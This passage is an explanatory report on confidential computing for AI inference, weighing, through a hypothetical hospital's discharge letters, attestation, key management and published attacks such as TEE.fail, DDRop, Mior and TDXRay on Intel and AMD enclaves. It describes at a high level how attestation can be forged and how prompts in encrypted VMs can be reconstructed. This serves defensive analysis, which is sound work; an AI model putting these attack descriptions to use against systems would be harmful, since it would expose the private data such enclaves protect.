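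*OpenPcc* also objects that Apple both runs the original service and makes the chips that attest to it. The version on Google Cloud partly addresses this. Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, and it keeps a ledger of all the hardware. These measures should prevent a single dishonest or hacked chip maker from defeating the attestation. However, Apple said when it announced the system that it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

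Google already publishes the hashes of its binaries before using them. In reply to NCC Group's findings, it said that future releases will let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the code. Anderson and colleagues reported that, as of November 2025, only Google and auditors it had given internal access could verify whether anyone had compromised the system. They also couldn't tell whether the log covered all security-relevant configuration files or had a gap like the one Trail of Bits found at Meta.

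Meta says it keeps only a minimal set of files private, none of which contain code. These are mainly the models and the system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. These files still matter because they help determine what the model puts in a web search. heise online reports that the two outside auditors of Private Processing, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, both concluded that its security ultimately depends on assumptions of trust.

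Open designs avoid much of this. One is OpenPCC, from the company Confident Security, which is separate from the academic prototype of nearly the same name. Axios' *New open-source wrapper keeps AI data private* (2025) describes it as an open-source standard from former Apple and Databricks engineers. Anyone can read the code and run it on their own infrastructure, according to its public repository. This would help the hospital only if its provider used the published code unchanged and published whatever it added. Even then, some of the software, such as Nvidia's CUDA, would remain closed.

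### When the measurement changes overnight

Suppose the hospital's security team spends a month reviewing the AI company's software and approves its measurement. If the company then patches a flaw in the operating system, the enclave reports a completely different hash, and the hospital can't tell from it whether the company has fixed a bug or added a back door.

The hospital could refuse to connect until it has reviewed the new version. Doctors would have no summaries in the meantime, and the review might never catch up with new releases. Meta releases a new base image for its VMs every week, and each one expires within weeks. Staying on an old version would also be dangerous, because researchers have published attacks on older AMD firmware.

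The verifier could instead accept any version that the AI company signs. The check would then prove only that the software came from the company. It would not protect against a release that the company made in bad faith or under a court order (premise 6).

Accepting any software version listed in a public log is a reasonable compromise, and roughly what WhatsApp does. The company can still release harmful software, but it has to leave a record. Researchers may discover the problem late, because Meta may wait up to about 90 days before giving them the binary when a release contains security fixes that are still confidential. A dozen weekly versions could follow in that time, and finding the problem would not undo the exposure of data that had already been read.

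Meta can also revoke a version. It publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and clients reject lists more than a day old. But Meta designed revocation for accidental releases and writes the list itself, so the mechanism offers no protection against Meta.

The hospital could make the compromise safer by asking for notice before each release and paying an outside reviewer to examine the changes, since few hospitals could do this themselves. Meta's log would suit such reviews because it lists the operating system, the application and other parts separately.

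### A customer who never checks

The WhatsApp app compares the hashes for its users and refuses to connect if the check fails. The hospital would probably reach the model through its own software, which will not make this check unless its programmers add it. With only an ordinary encrypted connection, the software will send the letters to whichever server holds the right web certificate, whether or not that server runs an enclave.

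Open-source kits from Google Cloud, announced in *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), can help by building the attestation check into the customer's program and encrypting each prompt for the enclave. *Confidential Inference Systems*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, requires that the model owner be able to verify the software but lists the equivalent ability for the data owner as optional. The paper calls this option beneficial, but a provider could follow its design and never let the hospital verify the software.

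The hospital has to check for itself instead of relying on more careful customers to notice a problem. Relying on others works best when the provider cannot tell customers apart. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* makes this a core requirement called non-targetability, meaning that an attacker should not be able to target particular users. Meta sends requests through another company's relay to hide users' internet addresses, and uses anonymous credentials. The hospital, however, has an account that the AI company bills, so the company could recognize the hospital's requests and send them to a different machine while everyone else's checks succeeded.

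An automatic check is also only as reliable as the program that performs it. Meta writes the WhatsApp app and Apple writes the iPhone's software, and either company could release a version that checks less. Outsiders would have to monitor the software on the phone as well as the server.

### A verifier that belongs to the provider

In Google's Private AI Compute, the phone encrypts its data to a public key built into Google's software, without verifying the hardware's attestation report itself. The matching private key is held in Keystore, a Google key service that decrypts data only for servers with a valid token. Borg Prime, the central system that manages tasks across Google's network, issues a token after verifying the server's attestation. Users therefore rely on Google's word that it has checked its own servers.

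Anderson and colleagues found that this gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, because no single employee can subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPUs. It does not protect users if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data. Google could have Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server that sends copies of the data elsewhere. The consultants consider this power unavoidable because Google designs and builds the chips that process the data, and they knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had failed to adopt.

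Their argument is convincing about the chips but less convincing about the verifier. Google could let phones verify the reports themselves, as WhatsApp does, or use an outside service. It would still control the TPUs, but misusing them would probably be much harder than issuing a false token. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) nonetheless says that user data is unavailable to anyone but the user, "including Google". NCC Group's findings support that statement for Google employees acting alone, but not for Google as a company.

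Google already offers an outside verifier to some business customers. According to Lugani and Narjala, users of Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for processing shared data in enclaves, can now have Intel Trust Authority check the attestation before they release keys. NCC Group (2025) reviewed a setup of this kind that stored its data on Amazon's cloud, and concluded that it removed the need for implicit trust in Google. But if the processor is also Intel's, Intel makes the chip, certifies its key and verifies its report. The customer gains a verifier that doesn't operate the machines, but Intel and Google are both US companies, which matters for premises 5 and 6.

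### Whose word is left

With enough effort, the hospital could stop relying on several of these parties. It could write its own client instead of using the provider's, and keep its own list of approved measurements instead of using Cloudflare's log. If the AI company published its source code, the hospital could also hire reviewers to read and rebuild it.

CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* describes a test of joint CPU and H100 attestation on Google Cloud. The basic guarantees worked as intended, but the testers could not obtain the source code of the VM's firmware, even though the attestation included its hash. Customers also cannot open up the chips beneath that firmware and compare them with a published design. If AMD certified a key that did not belong to a genuine chip, a false report signed with that key would pass the signature check. Anderson and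 colleagues write that those who design and build the hardware keep the power to extract data "whether they want it or not".

Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust is the best available response, because one vendor alone could not deceive the customer. An ordinary deployment in Frankfurt on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs would probably not have this protection. The hospital would have to take AMD's word for the processor and Nvidia's for the GPU. Unless the AI company let outsiders inspect its code, the hospital would also have to take that company's word for what the program does with the letters.

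## Who can cause decryption when the customer manages the keys

Premise 3, that only the customer can cause decryption, matters most for encrypted copies of a letter that stay outside the enclave in caches, saved conversations and backups.

Several companies sell products that seem to give customers control over decryption. OpenAI offers Enterprise Key Management, with which customers "can control their own encryption keys", according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. That is accurate, but others may also have permission to use a key that the customer controls, and the key protects only stored data.

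### Two keys for one letter

Cloud services usually protect stored data by envelope encryption, which uses two keys. Suppose the AI company saves a discharge letter so that a doctor can return to it later. Its software encrypts the letter with a random key, the data key. A second key, the master key, encrypts the data key. The software stores the encrypted letter and the encrypted data key together. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, compares this to an envelope holding both. To read the letter again, the software sends the encrypted data key to the system that holds the master key, gets the decrypted data key back, and uses it to decrypt the letter.

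The master key normally stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device designed never to release it in readable form. The module handles only the small data keys, so it can protect an archive of any size, and destroying one master key makes the whole archive unreadable. Whoever guards the master key decides when to release a data key but can't control how it is used afterward, because software that has the readable data key can decrypt the data it protects without another request to the module.

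### Four arrangements

When a company describes a key as customer-managed, it usually means the master key. There are four main arrangements:

- **Provider-held key.** The provider creates, stores and uses the master key. This is the default for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*.
- **Customer-managed key in the provider's key service.** The master key is in a module that the provider runs. The customer writes the policy that determines who may use the key, and can disable or delete it.
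- **External key.** The master key is in hardware outside the provider's data centers, which the customer or a third party runs. The provider's key service sends data keys there for decryption.
- **Attested key release.** A key service hands over a key only to an enclave whose attestation matches an approved measurement. Either the provider or the customer may run that key service.

OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management is a customer-managed key arrangement that involves another company. The customer keeps the master key in its own account with AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure or, for some products, Oracle. OpenAI also lets that account forward requests to an external key, a step OpenAI cannot see.

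### Permission is enough

The customer controls a master key "which OpenAI never sees", according to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*. But to use the feature, the customer must give OpenAI's account permission to encrypt and decrypt with that key. OpenAI sends an encrypted data key to the customer's key service, which returns it decrypted, so OpenAI can read everything the master key protects without learning the master key itself.

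Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a key service changes what an attacker needs for decryption from "knowing the key" to "having authorization" under the service's policy. Microsoft similarly distinguishes extracting a key from misusing the key service. A hardware module defends very well against extraction but does little against misuse, because a request from an intruder with valid permissions looks like any other.

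Anyone who can edit a key's permissions can cause decryption. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a model owner stores encrypted weights on AWS, and an attacker takes over its administrator account. The attacker finds the weights and the key that protects them, then uses a "simple policy edit" to gain permission to decrypt, without having to learn the key or break into a module. The hospital's stored letters would be exposed in the same way if someone took over its administrator account. The key service would treat the attacker as the customer, so premise 3 would be formally true even though an outsider could read the letters.

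Separating the people who manage a key from those who use it offers limited protection. On AWS, the default policy lets key administrators manage a key without using it, but AWS warns that they can give themselves further permissions. Azure's Managed HSM, a key service that gives each customer a dedicated module partition, is stricter in that the owner of the customer's Azure subscription cannot seize the keys. However, Microsoft acknowledges that a global administrator of the customer's user accounts can change the list of who may use them. The hospital's IT department may therefore need as much scrutiny as the cloud company's technicians.

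The cloud company might also bypass the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a cloud company "essentially has access" to a key service it runs. Microsoft disputes this for Managed HSM. Access control there runs in Intel enclaves that no Microsoft operator can read, even with physical access to the machine, according to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*.

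If that is right, a rogue employee has a much harder task. But Microsoft writes the software in those enclaves, so the hospital would face the same question about the key service as it does about the model's software under premise 2. Microsoft offers proof that a key was created, and remains, inside certified hardware. This is evidence that the key has not been extracted, but it is little evidence of how the service will apply its permissions after the next update.

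### A prompt in ordinary memory

Customer-managed keys don't protect data while a model is processing it on a conventional machine, because the data has to be readable in memory. The network connection uses separate keys, and the customer's master key matters only when the software saves something.

In OpenAI's design, OpenAI generates the data keys, so it has both the letter and a data key in readable form before it asks the hospital's key service for anything. If the hospital refused the request, OpenAI could not save the conversation under the hospital's key, but it would already have had the letter.

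Google Cloud's Key Access Justifications feature gives customers a reason for each use of their keys, but it "only governs the transition from data-at-rest to data-in-use", according to the company's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. On its business page, OpenAI promises encryption at rest and in transit but does not mention data in use.

The hospital should also ask which stored records its key covers. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.

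### What revocation stops

The customer's greatest power under these arrangements is to revoke the key. OpenAI says ChatGPT Enterprise users can then no longer read earlier conversations. Customers who connect their own software lose access to their saved responses, old batch files and fine-tuned models. OpenAI also can't encrypt new data, so a ChatGPT workspace eventually stops working. If the customer permanently loses or destroys the key, nobody can recover the data.

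Revocation doesn't take effect immediately, because services keep unencrypted data keys in memory to avoid requesting them every time. At OpenAI the delay is typically up to an hour, during which OpenAI can still read stored data whose keys it has cached. It is unclear how much data one cached key would expose, because OpenAI says in one answer that it replaces the keys for new data every 24 hours and in another about every 60 minutes.

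Caching also makes the customer's logs less useful. The hospital's key service would record when OpenAI asked it to decrypt a data key, but not how many letters OpenAI then read with the cached key, or why.

The delay can be far longer for a virtual disk. When a machine on AWS attaches an encrypted disk, the data key stays in the machine's hardware until the disk is detached. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, revoking the master key has no immediate effect on the machine or the disk, so the machine keeps reading and writing. AWS notes such a disk may run for months without another call to the key service. If the AI company's servers used a disk like this, the hospital would need the company's cooperation to make the revocation effective.

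Revocation also can't recall a letter that someone has already copied in readable form. If a hospital suspects misuse, rotating its key won't protect its older letters, because rotation, unlike revocation, creates new key material for new data and leaves old data readable.

Revocation is mainly an emergency measure, because it makes the existing data in a workspace permanently inaccessible. For this reason, OpenAI advises customers to test it only in a separate workspace. A hospital that had kept the original letters elsewhere would lose only the summaries and conversations, which seems a good reason to do so.

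### Keys outside the cloud

An external key lets the hospital refuse requests without relying on the cloud company's software. With AWS's *External key stores*, the customer runs the system that holds the key and a proxy, a program that receives AWS's requests. AWS encrypts each data key with its own key material, and the customer's system encrypts the result again, so neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt it alone. An attacker who edits the permissions at AWS still needs the customer's proxy to accept the request, and the customer can switch the proxy off at any time.

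The protection depends on how well the proxy screens requests. The proxy has to answer around the clock, so the hospital can't have two managers approve each decryption. AWS sends the identity of the account that made the request, which lets the proxy apply its own rules. But Microsoft points out that such a proxy may know only that the request came from the cloud's key service, and can't check whether that service authorized it properly. An external key should therefore stop many attackers with a stolen AWS account, but it offers much less protection against a cloud company that misdescribes its own requests.

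Google goes further by attaching a reason code to each request to use a key. The reasons Google Cloud lists for its employees needing a customer's keys include making backups, resolving support requests, debugging and investigating abuse. A customer can allow some reasons and refuse others, and with certain products the external key system, rather than Google, enforces those choices. This could help a hospital that wants the service to work but doesn't want support staff to read its letters. However, Google's own systems generate the codes, so the hospital still has to trust that they are accurate.

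The companies that sell external keys do not recommend them to most customers. AWS expects that, for most workloads, the extra work and the risks to availability and performance will outweigh the "perceived security benefits". Its key service cannot operate if the customer's system typically takes more than 250 milliseconds to respond. One AWS product manager compared using external keys to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". Microsoft's version is a preview that customers have to request, and it covers only data at rest. Microsoft says its purpose is to meet regulatory constraints, "not increasing baseline security".

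Both companies would rather sell their own key services, so they have a commercial interest in this advice. It understates the value of being able to refuse a request in a way that an attacker inside the cloud can't override. But they have a point about the hospital's main concern, because every approved request leaves a readable data key on the provider's side.

### Release to an attested enclave

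Attested key release changes where that data key becomes readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the steps in a reference design for model weights, and the same steps would work for stored letters:

1. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It sends the key service the encrypted data key, together with an attestation that contains its measurement and the public key.
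3. The key service checks the attestation against its policy.
4. If they match, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, and sends it back.

On AWS, a decryption request that includes an attestation from one of the company's enclaves gets only an encrypted reply, which the host carries but cannot read.

The strength of this protection depends on what the policy requires. An example from AWS lets only an enclave with one particular hash decrypt personal data. The example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires an AMD confidential VM that Azure considers compliant, but doesn't specify the application inside. A hospital that copied it unchanged would check the type of machine but not the program that reads the letters.

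A key policy can also require attestation in one rule and allow decryption without it in another. If nobody writes a policy for a new key, AWS creates one that gives the owning account full access, including decryption, and recommends narrowing it. Unless that access is narrowed, the account could decrypt the data without an enclave. Anyone who can edit the policy could also remove the attestation requirement, so a stolen administrator account is again a risk.

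Azure partly remedies this by letting a customer mark a release policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it, according to Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface*. But an immutable policy that names one measurement would lock out the next version of the software, so the hospital would have to create a new key and re-encrypt its data keys for each version.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can also reach the protected data by running a retired enclave with a known flaw, if the policy still accepts that version. If the policy is immutable, the hospital could probably respond only by disabling the key.

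The policy also relies on whoever verifies the attestation. The Azure guide says that the key service accepts only the findings of Microsoft's own attestation service, but Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says that other services may work if they follow the expected format. If a hospital used only Microsoft's services, one company would run the machine, verify the enclave and store the key.

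Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two alternatives to having the cloud company run the key service. The data owner can run it on its own machine, but they call it challenging to build the service securely and validate attestations correctly. Alternatively, the service can run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. But some enclaves have no persistent storage, and a key held only in memory would be lost when the enclave stopped.

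### The hospital's letters under each arrangement

The table is for the case where the hospital bought the model through a cloud platform, so one company both sells the service and runs the machines. The intruder has administrator rights over those machines. "At rest" means saved letters, and "in use" means letters that the model is processing.

| Arrangement | Employee acting alone | Intruder with administrator rights | Provider as a company |
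|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held key, at rest | Letters, if the job gives access to them | Letters | Letters |
| Customer-managed key, at rest | Letters, if the job includes a tool that may use the key | Letters, by using the service's permissions or editing the policy | Letters, at least until the hospital revokes the key |
| External key, at rest | Letters, if the hospital's proxy accepts the request | Letters, if the proxy accepts the request or a data key is cached | Letters, until the hospital cuts off the key and cached data keys expire |
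| Provider-held, customer-managed or external key, in use | Letters, if the job gives access to the machine's memory | Letters | Letters |
| Attested key release, at rest | Nothing | Nothing, unless the intruder can also edit the key policy | Nothing if the hospital runs the key service, possibly letters if the provider does |
| Attested key release, in use | Nothing, if the enclave's isolation holds | Nothing, if the enclave's isolation holds | Whatever the approved code sends out |

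In the original example, the AI company and the cloud company are separate. If the hospital used a feature like OpenAI's, the AI company could read saved letters because it would have permission to use the key, and the cloud company could read letters in use because it controls the machines. If the hospital kept the key with a different cloud company, a breach of the key service alone would expose no letters. But the AI company could still read as much as before, and a court could order it to hand over what it can decrypt.

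Attested release can make premise 3 nearly true, but only if the hospital controls the key policy and premises 1, 2 and 4 also hold. Letters sent for immediate processing don't need a key service, because the hospital can encrypt each one directly for the enclave. There is then no key policy for anyone to edit. If the hospital also stores the finished summaries on its own systems and has the enclave keep nothing, the provider has no saved letters to decrypt.

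## Published attacks on enclaves and what they require

Published attacks contradict premise 4, which says that the letters stay secret even from someone who has the hardware in hand. Researchers have broken both Intel and AMD enclaves with homemade devices costing $50 to $1,000. AMD does not plan to fix the weaknesses these devices exploit, and Intel has told researchers that it cannot update the memory encryption in its current processors.

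Other attacks require only control of the server's software or a mistake in the chip maker's firmware. Intel and AMD patch most of these, sometimes months after learning of them. The access an attack requires matters as much as its result, because that access determines which of the parties the hospital wants to keep away from its data could carry out the attack.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company published TEE.fail, an attack on servers that use DDR5, the type of memory in current cloud servers. The attacker needs physical access to open the server and place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module, where it can record the encrypted data passing between them. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A remote intruder lacks physical access, but the cloud company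 has both.

Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, and they think a hobbyist could do the same. They used it to recover attestation keys from Intel servers with the latest security updates. Anyone with such a key can sign a report stating that any program they like is running in a genuine enclave.

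The team then tried the stolen keys on real products, including dstack, Phala's software for running applications in confidential VMs. They ran two applications outside any enclave, one of them a chat interface for a language model, and both still passed attestation, including Nvidia's check of the GPU. To do this, they forged the Intel report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer.

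TEE.fail therefore got around Nvidia's confidential mode without breaking the GPU. The Nvidia report was accurate, but it described a different machine from the one in use. The approved software in the VM would normally detect the mismatch, but once the CPU's report is forged, nobody can know whether that software is running. If the hospital sent letters to such a server, the server's operator could read all of them.

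The results on AMD processors were narrower. The team did not report extracting AMD's attestation keys, whereas Intel's pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them in encrypted form. The team did recover signing keys from a program running in a confidential VM on a recent AMD processor with AMD's ciphertext hiding feature on. This feature stops the host's software from reading even the encrypted contents of memory, but it can't stop a device wired to the memory from reading them.

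### Why the encryption leaks patterns

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext of each small block depends only on the key, the block's contents and its address, so writing the same contents to the same address again produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program in the enclave uses one block of memory to store only whether the current patient smokes. Someone watching that address sees one of two encrypted values for each patient. The observer can't decrypt them but can tell which patients have the same answer. If the observer knows that a particular patient smokes, they can work out what both values mean and learn every other patient's answer.

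A discharge letter in ordinary prose reveals much less, because long passages rarely recur exactly at the same address. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the technique as reading "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. The researchers were trying to obtain cryptographic keys, and some calculations with those keys produce such data.

Encryption that changes with every write would hide these patterns. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had it, and also protected against someone altering memory or restoring old contents, but they supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these protections to reach 1 TB on servers. The researchers expect attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable future because the encryption engine is part of the processor's circuitry. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, also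 considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

### What one stolen key opens

An attacker who reads one server's memory gets the data on that server. Stealing an attestation key is more useful, because the key works on other machines. The attacker can extract it from any suitable Intel server, perhaps one they own, and then use it to pass off ordinary computers as enclaves.

The hospital's letters still have to reach one of those computers. An outsider would have to redirect them, which may be possible. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can divert attested connections to a compromised machine. The AI company could do this much more easily because it chooses which server answers the hospital's requests, and it would not need access to the cloud company's building in Frankfurt.

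A stolen key could also open stored data, because a forged report can satisfy a policy for attested key release. Researchers did something similar in WireTap, an earlier attack. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on Intel enclaves, and received the secret its members share. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes that test and quotes the researchers' advice not to let "arbitrary entities" join as trusted nodes.

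Letters that the hospital had already encrypted for genuine enclaves would stay secret, because each enclave makes its own encryption key. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft, and Sakurai notes that revocation can take time.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

WireTap and Battering RAM appeared shortly before TEE.fail and targeted servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap cost under $1,000 and took under 45 minutes to recover a signing key from SGX, Intel's older enclave technology for single programs. Battering RAM cost about $50 and worked on both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News (2025). Unlike WireTap, it could change what the processor read from memory as well as observe it.

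DDR5's different command format blocked Battering RAM's technique, but only for less than a year. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented the first device that actively interferes with DDR5. The device makes the memory silently discard selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. The processor can't detect this because the encryption doesn't show whether data is current.

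The DDRop device costs $159, not counting design and assembly, and takes minutes to install. After that, someone who controls the host's software can carry out the whole attack remotely. The equipment for TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. DDRop affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and the most serious published results are for TDX.

The results on TDX depend on which of its two memory modes the operator uses. In the default mode, the researchers switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings. The VM kept running, and its attestation showed nothing unusual. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that they demonstrated this only in the default mode. In the optional mode, which adds cryptographic integrity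 checks, they could still give their own malicious VM the measurement of a trusted one.

Intel (2025) recommends the stronger mode for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The hospital should ask for it, but DDRop shows that it is not enough. An operator could still run altered software on a real, fully updated Intel processor and obtain a validly signed report that describes the approved version.

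### Attacks through the host's software

A remote intruder can't install an interposer but may be able to take over the hypervisor. Enclaves are supposed to withstand a compromised hypervisor, so successful attacks through the hypervisor also undermine premise 1.

According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, CacheWarp (2023) was the first software attack to defeat the tampering protection in AMD's SEV-SNP. In 2024, Heckler and WeSee compromised confidential VMs using false interrupts, the signals that tell a processor to stop and handle an event. In October 2025, RMPocalypse corrupted the table in which an AMD processor records who owns each page of memory.

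At least four more attacks on SEV-SNP appeared in 2026. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German research center CISPA, exploited a flaw in how AMD processors keep track of a running program. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misdirected data inside the processor during startup. Two more, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

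| Attack | Control the attacker needs | What the researchers did | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Host software | Recovered cryptographic keys and bypassed logins | Updates, some dated October 2025 |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Host software | Read and changed a VM's memory, forged attestation | Firmware for three processor generations |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS, plus an attached device such as a graphics card | Read and changed a VM's memory, forged attestation | Firmware dated August, with platform firmware planned for December |
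| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | Recovered a disk-encryption key and other data from a test VM | Microcode dated August, with platform firmware planned for November |

Mior is probably the most worrying of the four. It requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, which every cloud company has but few intruders do. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should have withstood the attack. In one test, the team switched on debugging for a VM that prohibited it and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another, a malicious VM presented a harmless VM's measurement. *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, and it worked even with ciphertext hiding on. The team tested only one AMD processor and had to modify the BIOS to do so.

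Skyfall's result is more limited because the researchers recovered the disk key from a test VM they had changed to pause at the right moment. They think a real attacker could get the same effect with a known technique. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack also exposed the processor's own protected data.

AMD fixes flaws like these, and the attestation report lists firmware versions, so the hospital can refuse servers without the necessary updates. The delay before AMD publishes guidance is harder to deal with. The Fabricked team told AMD about its attack in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. During those eight months, a customer who checked every report would have had no reason to refuse a vulnerable server. A state acting covertly may also know of flaws that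 nobody has reported, and the steady run of discoveries suggests that more exist.

On November 11, 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD had disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Fixes for some of the 200-plus vulnerabilities were still pending or unavailable.

### Reading a prompt without decrypting it

Some software attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, power use or the order in which a program accesses memory, without breaking the encryption. The most relevant to the hospital is TDXRay, which traces the memory accesses of a VM protected by TDX. According to Unmitigated Risk, researchers used it to reconstruct users' prompts to a language model in an encrypted VM.

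This is possible in principle because software that processes text often uses different parts of memory for different words. An attacker who can see which parts it uses, and in which order, may be able to work out the words. This could expose the letters themselves without a key or a forged report. The attacker has to control the host, so it could be the cloud company or an intruder who had taken over the hypervisor.

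AMD reviewed *TDXRay* to see whether it affected AMD's own products, and concluded that all the techniques were already known, documented and outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection. PowerHooK recovers parts of encryption keys by measuring the processor's power use. AMD called it a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities and pointed out that it needs access to the processor's power readings.

So the software running in the enclave has to protect itself against side channels, for example by accessing memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the text. An attestation report doesn't show whether the AI company's software does this, so the hospital would have to ask.

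### When the chip maker's own firmware fails

The attestation system works only if nobody but AMD can produce firmware its chips will accept, and the root secret in each chip stays there. Researchers have found exceptions to both conditions.

In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure method to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. An attacker who controlled the host could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. AMD has since issued updates.

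A flaw in EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, may be harder to repair. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from one of these processors using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host, including the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. Another team extracted secrets from AMD chips in 2021, but needed physical access to disturb the chip's power supply.

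AMD uses the root secret to stop servers with old firmware from passing as updated. The signing key for an old version can't be used to calculate the key for a newer one, but an attacker with the root secret can calculate them all. A server running old, vulnerable firmware could then claim to have every update and meet the hospital's requirement for a minimum version.

The attack begins with a flaw that AMD acknowledged in 2021. In May 2026, AMD published a notice about the new way to exploit it. Most of the fixes Shen and Qin propose would change the chip or code permanently stored in it, so they would probably come too late for Milan processors already in use. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on that generation, which the hospital could reasonably refuse to use.

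### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD have given much the same response to each interposer. Intel says that attacks like TEE.fail were already out of scope. It also says that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not acting on another physical attack.

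One argument for this position is that a threat model defines for customers what a product is designed to withstand, so an attack outside it doesn't show that the product is defective. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, argues that the interposer attacks "confirm rather than refute" AMD's decision to exclude them. It adds that this exclusion requires customers to trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack the hardware.

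The hospital wanted an enclave so that it would not have to trust the host. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers designed server enclaves for data centers whose operator takes care of physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. They advise, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways someone might get access to install DDRop, all of which worry the hospital: as a data center insider, by tampering with equipment during delivery, or through legal compulsion by a government.

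The critics are probably right that customers have been led to expect too much of enclaves. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from companies large and small. Microsoft, for instance, claims that its Managed HSM enclaves are safe even from operators with physical access. That claim is hard to reconcile with the published attacks on Intel processors, unless Microsoft's machines have protections that ordinary servers lack.

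But the vendors are right that an enclave can be useful without meeting this standard. It still stops an employee who has only an administrator's account, and it forces the cloud company to deliberately tamper with hardware to get at the data. A company might well read a convenient log file, but it is much less likely to wire a device into its own server. This is a good reason to use an enclave, but not a reason to accept premise 4.

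### Guards and lists of known machines

Defenders of confidential computing often cite the guards at large data centers, who help against strangers but not against the company that employs them. Guards also make an attack harder for a technician acting alone, who would need time with the right server and control of its software. DDRop has weakened this defense, because the attacker's visit to the server now takes minutes and could pass for routine maintenance.

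A second defense is to make attestation prove which machine is running the software, as well as which software it is. Every processor has a unique identifier, and somebody the customer trusts can vouch for a list of these identifiers. Meta's log of authorized machines and Apple's hardware ledger serve this purpose. Sakurai compares several more general schemes, including Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) from *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

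| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD, for a registered cloud company | Only for SEV-SNP, and intended for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Only for SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that manages the machine | A prototype, which assumes the organization's buildings are secure |
| DCEA | The cloud company, using a separate security module | The module has weaknesses of its own and takes 300–550 milliseconds to respond |
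| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations | Costly registration, which may include a visit by a witness |

These schemes add little delay for the customer. Sakurai measured about five extra milliseconds per check for TEE Anchor on Intel machines. They also protect against a key stolen elsewhere, because Intel's certificate ties each key to the identifier of the chip it came from. If the AI company took a key from a server in its own office and forged a report with it, the chip's identifier would not be on the list of machines in Frankfurt, and the hospital's computer would refuse to connect. Of the defenses available today, the hospital should probably insist on this one first.

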